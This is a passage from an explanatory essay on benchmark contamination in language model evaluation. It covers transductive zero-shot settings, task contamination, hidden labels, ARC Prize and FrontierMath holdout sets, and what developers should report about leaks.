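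Some researchers divide the transductive setting further. *Learning Semantic Ambiguities for Zero-Shot Learning* (2022) describes a "class-transductive" setting, in which the model has descriptions of the test classes during training, and an "instance-transductive" setting, in which it also has unlabelled images of them. Guideline contamination is the nearest equivalent of the class-transductive setting in language model testing.

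More recent work still distinguishes between the inductive and transductive settings. *Label Propagation for Zero-shot Classification with Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports results for both on 14 datasets. Methods that use unlabelled images take them from the training set in the inductive setting and from the test set in the transductive setting. Both settings measure accuracy on the test images, so the difference shows how much it helps to have those exact images. *Generate, Transduct, Adapt* (2025) also attributes part of its method's advantage to having the test images in advance.

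*A Review of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning Methods* (2020) calls the transductive setting impractical, since unlabelled images of every new class may not be available. It also notes that some studies train on all the unlabelled test images, while others train on one half and test on the other. *Transductive Zero-Shot Learning for 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2019) tried the second approach, swapping the halves and averaging the two results. Both of the methods tested scored higher this way, even though they had no access to the items they were tested on, apparently because splitting the data made the task easier. A protocol that looks fairer can therefore also change the difficulty of the test.

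Image researchers name the setting and compare results within it, so they don't have to agree on whether unlabelled test images are contamination. The same approach would work for language models. If a search of the training data finds the test inputs but not their labels, the model's score is a transductive zero-shot score. The term "transductive" tells readers that the inputs were in the training data, but not how much they helped. GFZSL's gain of almost 15 points can't be used to estimate the effect of an accidental leak, because it came from a method built to use the unlabelled images.

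### Learning the task without the test items

A model can also learn a task without training on any of the test items. Thousands of other psychology questions with answer keys would teach it how to answer multiple-choice psychology questions, even if the ACT question wasn't among them. The unanswered forum post, by contrast, exposes the model to a test item without showing it how to solve the task.

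Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, studied the first of these problems. They count a test as zero-shot only if the model has seen no examples of the task, so seeing labelled training examples is enough to rule it out. They say explicitly that a match for an input alone doesn't indicate task contamination, because the model must have seen the input together with its label. On this definition, a zero-shot claim still holds if the model has seen the forum post, but not if it has seen the other psychology questions.

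"Task Contamination: Language Models May Not Be Few-Shot Anymore" tested 12 models on 16 classification tasks and one task of writing database queries. The models ranged from the original GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, an open model from 2023. For each model, the paper compared datasets released before and after its training data was collected, counting how often the model beat the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common label. Models beat the baseline significantly more often on the older datasets. On newer datasets where the paper found no sign of contamination, models rarely beat it by a statistically significant margin.

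The newer datasets might have been harder. To check this, Li and Flanigan looked at the accuracy of fine-tuned models on each dataset and found no relation to its release date (R² = 0.001). The newer tasks could still have been harder to do from instructions alone. There were also only four newer datasets for the later GPT-3 models and three for LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna.

They then searched the fine-tuning data of Alpaca and Vicuna, which are both based on LLaMA, for examples of the tasks. Vicuna's data contained 33 examples in the style of RTE and 28 in the style of QNLI, and its accuracy on these tasks was 10.6 and 10.0 points higher than LLaMA's. These gains are weak evidence that the examples raised accuracy, because larger changes occurred where no examples were found. Alpaca gained 24.2 points on CREPE, and Vicuna lost 23.2 points on CB.

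A dataset's release date can be a misleading guide to whether a model has seen its contents. GPT-3 models did unusually well on FOMC, although it came out after their training data was collected. FOMC's creators had experimented with these models before releasing it, and Li and Flanigan suggest that OpenAI may have trained on the data from those experiments. If the prompts were zero-shot, this would have leaked the inputs without their labels.

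The study is good evidence that many zero-shot results from that period weren't strictly zero-shot. Its finding that models can barely do new tasks no longer holds for current models, which can do many tasks that are newer than their training data.

### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, asked how exposure to a task affects comparisons between models. They don't regard training on the test task as malpractice. Such training includes adding question-answer examples to the pretraining data and choosing that data by how well it improves benchmark scores.

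They tested 56 base models and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. To compare the groups fairly, they fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in pretraining, c is the point at which scores begin to rise, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of the newer models at equal computing power. It was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

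Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same examples before testing it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to 0.5 points on both benchmarks and was no longer significant. The older models gained far more from the fine-tuning, which suggests that the newer ones had already had similar training.

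Leaked test items could also have given the newer models an advantage, so the researchers changed the format of two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. The usual test for both compares the probabilities that the model gives to each possible answer as a continuation of the question, without listing the options. In this format, the newer models were ahead by only 0.1 points on ARC and 1.2 on HellaSwag. When the same questions appeared with lettered options, as in MMLU, the gaps grew to 12.0 and 11.4 points. When the researchers removed the options from MMLU, the gap there almost disappeared.

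The questions and answers were the same in both formats, so simple recall of the answers is unlikely to explain such a large change. The newer models were mostly better at answering multiple-choice questions and didn't necessarily know more. Some items may still have leaked. A model that memorised the letter of each answer would also do better in the lettered format, though that wouldn't explain why training on other questions removed the gap.

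Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended this approach to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model on each benchmark's training set and checked whether different benchmarks then ranked the models in the same order. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Average τ rose from 0.52 before fine-tuning to 0.76 after it. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on an average of about 88% of model pairs, up from 76%.

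Equal fine-tuning is therefore a good way to compare models that developers will fine-tune anyway. It can't support a zero-shot claim, because the fine-tuned models are no longer being tested zero-shot. It also doesn't reliably remove the effect of leaked items. Fine-tuning hid the effect of a paired leak in Yang and colleagues' experiment but brought it back in Kocyigit and Yildirim's. Zhang and colleagues tested only models with up to 14 billion parameters, on benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples, so their results may not apply to the largest current models.

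### What "zero-shot" can still mean

Developers now train models on so many tasks that the strict definition rules out most zero-shot claims. This was already a problem in 2023, when OpenAI said it had included parts of the MATH and GSM8K training sets in GPT-4's training data. Sainz and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's GSM8K result didn't count as zero-shot in comparisons with other models.

The choice of pretraining web pages can raise a model's score on a benchmark even if the model trains on none of the benchmark's items. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, researchers selected pretraining documents to match a set of ten benchmarks. With one source of web text, they matched the results of a strong existing selection method using 55% as much computing power. Their models beat all the alternatives on nine of the ten benchmarks. Selecting documents for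 one benchmark usually gave the best results on it, but often lowered scores on the others.

Training on whole tasks raises the same issue. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 training tasks for AI agents that use the command line. The researchers compared each task's instructions with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench, leaving out the reference answers. This is a sensible check for reused or paraphrased test items. But even if it finds no overlap, the model has still been trained on command-line tasks before being tested on Terminal-Bench.

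For models of 2025 and 2026, "zero-shot" could mean any of the following:

| Meaning | What a tester needs to know |
|---|---|
| The prompt contains no solved examples | the prompt |
| The model didn't train on labelled examples from this benchmark | the training data, searched for the benchmark's training and test items |
| The model didn't train on labelled examples of this task from any source | the training data, searched for every form of the task |

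Most published scores support only the first meaning, which doesn't concern what the model learned beforehand. The second can realistically be established if the developer searches the training data. The third is almost impossible to establish for a common task such as answering multiple-choice questions or judging reviews. To show that a model can do something it hasn't trained on, a tester needs an unfamiliar task, such as one with rules that were invented after the training data was collected and are explained in the prompt.

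### A verdict on one QNLI score

Suppose a developer trains a model only on C4 and reports 75% on QNLI, with no solved examples in the prompt. Another model of the same size, trained on text without Wikipedia, scores 70%. The developer claims that the new model can determine whether a sentence answers a question, that it learned this without training on the task, and that it is better than the other model.

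The scores are invented, but Dodge and colleagues did find this leak in C4. It covers 53.6% of QNLI's test sentences and only 1.8% of its questions, with no sign of the labels, so in most cases only the sentence has leaked. If the model got every item with a leaked question right purely because of the leak, that would explain at most 1.8 of the 75 points. The leaked sentences could matter more because there are many more of them.

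New items from the same source would settle this. The tester can have people write questions about Wikipedia passages, as SQuAD's annotators did, to make two test sets of 5,000 items each. One set uses old passages that are in C4, and the other uses passages written after April 2019, the date of the web crawl behind C4. The tester then runs both models on both sets and uses the rival's scores to check whether the new passages are simply harder.

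If both models lose about the same amount on the new passages, the leak didn't matter, and the planted-leak experiments suggest that this is the likeliest outcome. But suppose the results are as follows:

| Test set | New model | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Original QNLI | 75% | 70% |
| New questions, old passages | 75% | 70% |
| New questions, new passages | 70% | 69% |

The new questions make no difference while the passages stay the same, so neither model depends on having seen the original questions. On the new passages, the new model loses 5 points and the rival loses 1. If that 1 point reflects the greater difficulty of the new passages, the leaked passages gave the new model an advantage of

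(75 − 70) − (70 − 69) = 4 points.

With 5,000 items in each set, the margin of error for this figure is about 2.5 points, so the advantage is probably real. The new model can still do the task on new text, but a fair estimate of its score is 71%, not 75%. It leads the rival by only 1 point on new passages, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points, so the claim that it is better no longer holds.

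Testing on fresh items can't show whether the model learned the task without training on it, because a model that had trained on the task would also do well on them. To find out, the developer has to search C4 for other questions printed with their answers, starting with SQuAD's training set. Without that search, the developer can say that the prompt contained no solved examples and that about half of the test sentences were in the training data, but not that the model had never trained on the task.

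## Withholding labels and reporting leaks

Benchmark makers often limit the damage from leaks by publishing the test inputs and keeping the labels secret. GLUE, the collection that includes QNLI, works this way. Anyone can download the test questions, run a model on them and upload its predictions to a server, which compares them with the hidden labels and returns a score. A web crawler that saves the test file gets only the inputs, so the file can cause input contamination but not input-and-label contamination. Leaked inputs alone usually inflate scores very little, so withholding the labels prevents most of the harm with little effort.

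Hiding the labels doesn't help if the answers are already public. HellaSwag's test labels are hidden, but many of its items come from WikiHow, where anyone can read the true continuation. A solution may even be older than the benchmark. FrontierMath is a set of very hard maths problems that mathematicians wrote to test AI, and nearly all of its answers are secret. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, appears to have solved one problem with the help of a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint.

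People or models can also supply the missing labels later. People post answers to exam questions on forums, and a developer can have a stronger model answer the published questions. The scoring server can also leak labels. On a test with 1,000 items, one more correct answer raises the score by 0.1 points. If a user changes one prediction and uploads the file again, the new score shows whether the change was right, which reveals the label when there are only two classes. Hosts can reduce this risk by limiting how often people submit.

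Hidden labels also make a benchmark less convenient to use. Li and colleagues note that HellaSwag and C-Eval withhold their test answers, so third-party platforms such as OpenCompass use the validation sets, whose answers are public. They add that most researchers prefer public sets even when the restricted ones are less likely to have leaked. Their audit used validation sets for four of its six benchmarks, including these two. C-Eval's validation set had the highest rate of input-and-label contamination, though people may have shared those exam questions with their answers anyway. Hiding the test labels doesn't protect a score from the validation set, so readers should check which set the tester used.

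### Leaks through testing

To test a model that runs only on a company's servers, a tester has to send the company the inputs. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) measured how much benchmark data reached OpenAI this way in the first year after ChatGPT's release, and found 212 relevant papers that had evaluated GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. OpenAI's terms allowed it to train on what individuals typed into the ChatGPT website, but not, from March 2023, on data sent through its API, the interface for other programs.

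In 90 of the 212 papers (42%), researchers had used the website. Balloccu and colleagues calculated that these researchers gave OpenAI about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets, and that more than half of the datasets leaked almost completely.

These figures count the samples that OpenAI could have trained on, whether or not it did. They depend on the assumption that a paper used the whole dataset unless it indicated otherwise. About 94% of the samples come from datasets counted as a whole, not divided into training and test items. Only 5.6%, or about 264,000 samples, come from sets identified in the papers as test or validation sets. However, the count leaves out unpublished experiments and anything that testers sent through the API before March 2023.

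A zero-shot prompt gives the company the input and an instruction for the task. Balloccu and colleagues argue that this combination is more useful for training than ordinary text, and cite a 2023 study by Zhengxiang Shi and Aldo Lipani in which texts with instructions improved a model even without labels. Dubey's similar experiment with Mistral 7B gave no evidence of inflation. Both results could be right if the benefit comes from practising the task, because other texts with the same instructions would then help just as much.

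Several of the papers also leaked labels. Some included solved examples in their prompts, while others gave ChatGPT the reference answers so that it could grade another system's output. In both cases, OpenAI received the input and its label in the same conversation. If the solved examples came from the training set, they did not reveal the test labels, but a later model trained on those conversations could no longer be considered zero-shot on the task.

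Balloccu and colleagues advise testers to read the model provider's current data policy, choose a form of access that doesn't allow training on their data, and report any benchmark that leaks. Recording the date of the test and the type of account also helps, because terms can change.

### The ARC Prize's semi-private set

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, has stricter rules for its ARC-AGI benchmarks. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow an unstated rule, and the model must apply the rule to a new grid. The foundation tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set of unpublished tasks. Its testing policy requires every provider to agree not to store the tasks (zero data retention). The testers also keep web search off, because a model's search queries could leak the tasks to the web.

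Some tasks may still leak over time under this policy, so the foundation releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. For its competition, it also has a fully private set that only a few trusted parties can access. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the foundation reports top scores only on the semi-private and private sets, to reduce the risk of contamination.

If a provider kept tasks from ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2, it would have the inputs and its own model's attempts but not the correct output grids. In ARC-AGI-3, the model makes a series of moves and the task responds. A log of a successful run would therefore contain a solution, even though the testers never sent one.

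The foundation compares scores on public and semi-private tasks to detect leaks. Suppose a model scores 80% on the public tasks, which may have been in its training data, and 65% on the semi-private ones. If a later model scores 80% on both, the semi-private tasks may have leaked, or the later model may be better at unfamiliar tasks. The gap also has to shrink as both scores approach 100%.

The comparison works better for checking submissions from outside teams. The foundation verifies a score only if the public and semi-private results differ by no more than 10 points for ARC-AGI-1, 3 for ARC-AGI-2 or 15 for ARC-AGI-3. The limits vary because the two sets are closer in difficulty in some versions than in others. A program tuned to the public tasks will usually fail this check if the tuning raises its public score by much more than the limit.

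### FrontierMath and its holdout sets

Epoch AI withheld only the labels of some FrontierMath problems and withheld other problems completely. The research organisation created the benchmark with funding from OpenAI, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems for it didn't know the details of this arrangement. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to the statements and solutions of all but a holdout set of 50. For those 50, OpenAI would receive only the statements.

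In a reply to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI described the holdout set as unseen by OpenAI. Under the published terms, only the solutions to that set were withheld. Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the FrontierMath material. Even if a developer keeps such an agreement, it can use any solutions it has to test successive versions of a model and release the one that scores best. This can raise the score without any test item entering the training data.

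Epoch AI later added a harder set, Tier 4, and withheld some of its problems completely. These were the numbers of private problems in early 2026:

| Set | OpenAI has statement and solution | OpenAI has statement only | OpenAI has neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 (290 problems) | 237 | 53 | 0 |
| Tier 4 (48 problems) | 28 | 0 | 20 |

On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% and 55%, respectively. Epoch AI says neither difference is statistically significant.

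For Tiers 1–3, the difference is 10 points with a margin of error of about 15, so access to the solutions could have added anywhere from nothing to more than 20 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 770 problems in each group, far more than FrontierMath has. The comparison also can't show whether seeing the problem statements helped, because OpenAI had all of them.

The Tier 4 comparison could reveal an advantage from the statements as well as the solutions, but the model did better on the problems that Epoch AI had withheld. An earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, also did better on the withheld problems, solving 10 of 20 compared with 5 of the 28 shared ones. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports no evidence of overfitting. However, the withheld problems may be easier, which could hide some inflation in the scores on the shared ones. Epoch AI could check this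 by comparing the scores on both groups for a model from a company that has none of the solutions.

Testing can also use up a holdout set. After technical problems with the API, Epoch AI ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website. This sent OpenAI the statements of the 20 withheld problems, as an API test would have. Epoch AI could avoid this risk with DeepSeek-V3.2 because its weights are public. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI ran that model on another company's servers "for data security". Epoch AI also lets models search the web in some tests. *FrontierMath Tier 4* justifies this by saying that the problems aren't public and that looking up papers is allowed. This addresses the risk that a model finds answers online, but not the ARC Prize's worry that search queries could leak the tasks.

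In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. Keeping the problems secret may have let these errors survive longer, since few outsiders could check them. The new version has 338 problems. As of November 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset.

At the release, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest scores, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4 (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Anthropic didn't have OpenAI's access to the problems, so a model can evidently reach high scores without that access.

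Another way to prevent solutions from leaking is to use unsolved problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Their statements are public, but they had no known solutions in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a program that checks proofs, so the testers don't need a reference answer. In the first tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and four other systems scored 0%. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that this doesn't fully prevent contamination, because a proof may rely heavily on existing literature. Once someone publishes a solution, later models can also train on it together with the problem.

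### Encryption, canaries and other safeguards

Jacovi and colleagues recommend encrypting test files and releasing them under a license that forbids redistribution. A crawler then saves only unreadable text, while testers with the key can still use the benchmark. Encryption protects inputs and labels equally well until somebody uploads a decrypted copy. Li and colleagues found some leaked HellaSwag items on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets, and expect that a ban on sharing would have prevented some leaks. They also warn that such bans make a benchmark less popular.

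Jacovi and colleagues would also drop items whose source gives away the answer. Li and colleagues recommend avoiding online material completely. They cite their input-only results for ARC, but these probably rest on only 24 questions. Winogrande supports their recommendation better, because their search found hardly any of its hand-written items.

A canary string is a long random code that benchmark makers put in their files. Developers can search their training data for the code and delete every document that contains it. Testers can also give a model the first few characters of the code. If the model completes it, the model probably trained on a document containing the code, but this doesn't show which items it saw or whether the labels were there. Neither method catches questions that people copy to another page without the code.

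A blocklist tells developers which web pages or sites to leave out of their training data. The first release of MMLU came with one. Li and colleagues checked it against the 4,077 leaked items they had found, and it would have prevented only 1.5% of the leaks. Blocking every page on the listed sites would have prevented 21%. The original links soon expired, and the questions spread to other sites. Most of the HellaSwag matches were on a few sites, so an up-to-date blocklist could be more effective for that benchmark.

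A model can't have trained on test items written after its training ended, although it may have trained on the texts they are based on. The items lose this advantage once someone publishes them or sends them to a company for testing. A fully private test set keeps the advantage longer but requires developers to hand over their models or programs, which companies with closed models may refuse.

| Safeguard | Stops leaked inputs? | Stops leaked pairs? | How it can fail |
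|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden labels | no | yes, at first | the answers exist elsewhere or someone supplies them |
| Encryption and licence terms | yes, from crawlers | yes, from crawlers | someone shares a decrypted copy |
| Canary strings | if developers filter for them | if developers filter for them | a copy doesn't include the string |
| Domain blocklists | from listed sites | from listed sites | the items spread to other sites |
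| Fresh items | yes, for older models | yes, for older models | later models train on them |
| Fully private sets | yes | yes | somebody breaks the access rules |

### What to report

No safeguard removes the need to look for leaks and publish the results. A developer's report should state:

1. **The parts and data searched.** It should say whether the developer searched for the question, the passage and the answer separately, and whether the search covered the final training data.
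2. **The matching rule.** The report needs to give the length of the shared sequence and the threshold for counting an item as leaked.
3. **Separate counts.** Readers need the number of test items that leaked as inputs only, as labels only, and as pairs.
4. **Scores on each subset.** Each score should have a margin of error.
5. **Exposure after pretraining.** This includes fine-tuning data, conversations with users, earlier test runs and any direct access to the benchmark.

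A matching rule that misses leaks makes a score look more reliable than it is. Singh and colleagues conclude that many prominent model releases underestimated the effect of contamination, probably for this reason. They recommend choosing the matching threshold separately for each model and benchmark. They also calculate an estimated performance gain, which is the score on the whole benchmark minus the score on the clean items. This accounts for how many items leaked, so a large difference on two items barely changes the estimate.

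The following invented results for a benchmark of 1,000 items show how subset scores help:

| Items | Number | Accuracy | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No match | 850 | 60% | ±3.3 points |
| Input found without label | 50 | 62% | ±13.5 points |
| Input found with label | 100 | 81% | ±7.7 points |
| All | 1,000 | 62.2% | ±3.0 points |

The estimated performance gain is 62.2 − 60 = 2.2 points. Nearly all of it comes from the paired items. The 50 input-only items are too few to show whether those leaks helped, so it would be wrong to report that they had no effect. The developer should also consider whether the leaked items were easier to begin with.

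Earlier reports often lacked much of this information. Li and colleagues note that OpenAI's contamination study for GPT-4 covered the pretraining data but not fine-tuning. Llama 2's developers reported contamination results for only two of more than 20 benchmarks.

The 2026 developer reports discussed earlier each meet part of the checklist. K2-Horizon's report does well on the first two points, but its contamination rate counts documents instead of test items. FLUX's report counts leaked items, but the search covered the raw data instead of the final version, and the report omits the search settings. Nemotron's report covers the later training stages, but its prompt-only search can't count each kind of leak separately.

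Readers also need to know which test set a score refers to and how the tester ran the model. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% on the semi-private set with the standard harness, the software that connects the model to the tasks. ARC Prize separately reports results from a second harness, which uses the provider's own tools for managing long conversations. A large difference between two scores may therefore come from the harness rather than a leak.

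According to the same announcement, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the second version of FrontierMath's Tier 4, which has 43 problems. If the test covered the whole tier, the model missed only one problem, so it missed at most one of those OpenAI had never received. Leaked solutions could then explain very little of the score. If the test covered only problems whose solutions OpenAI had, the score would be much weaker evidence of the model's ability.
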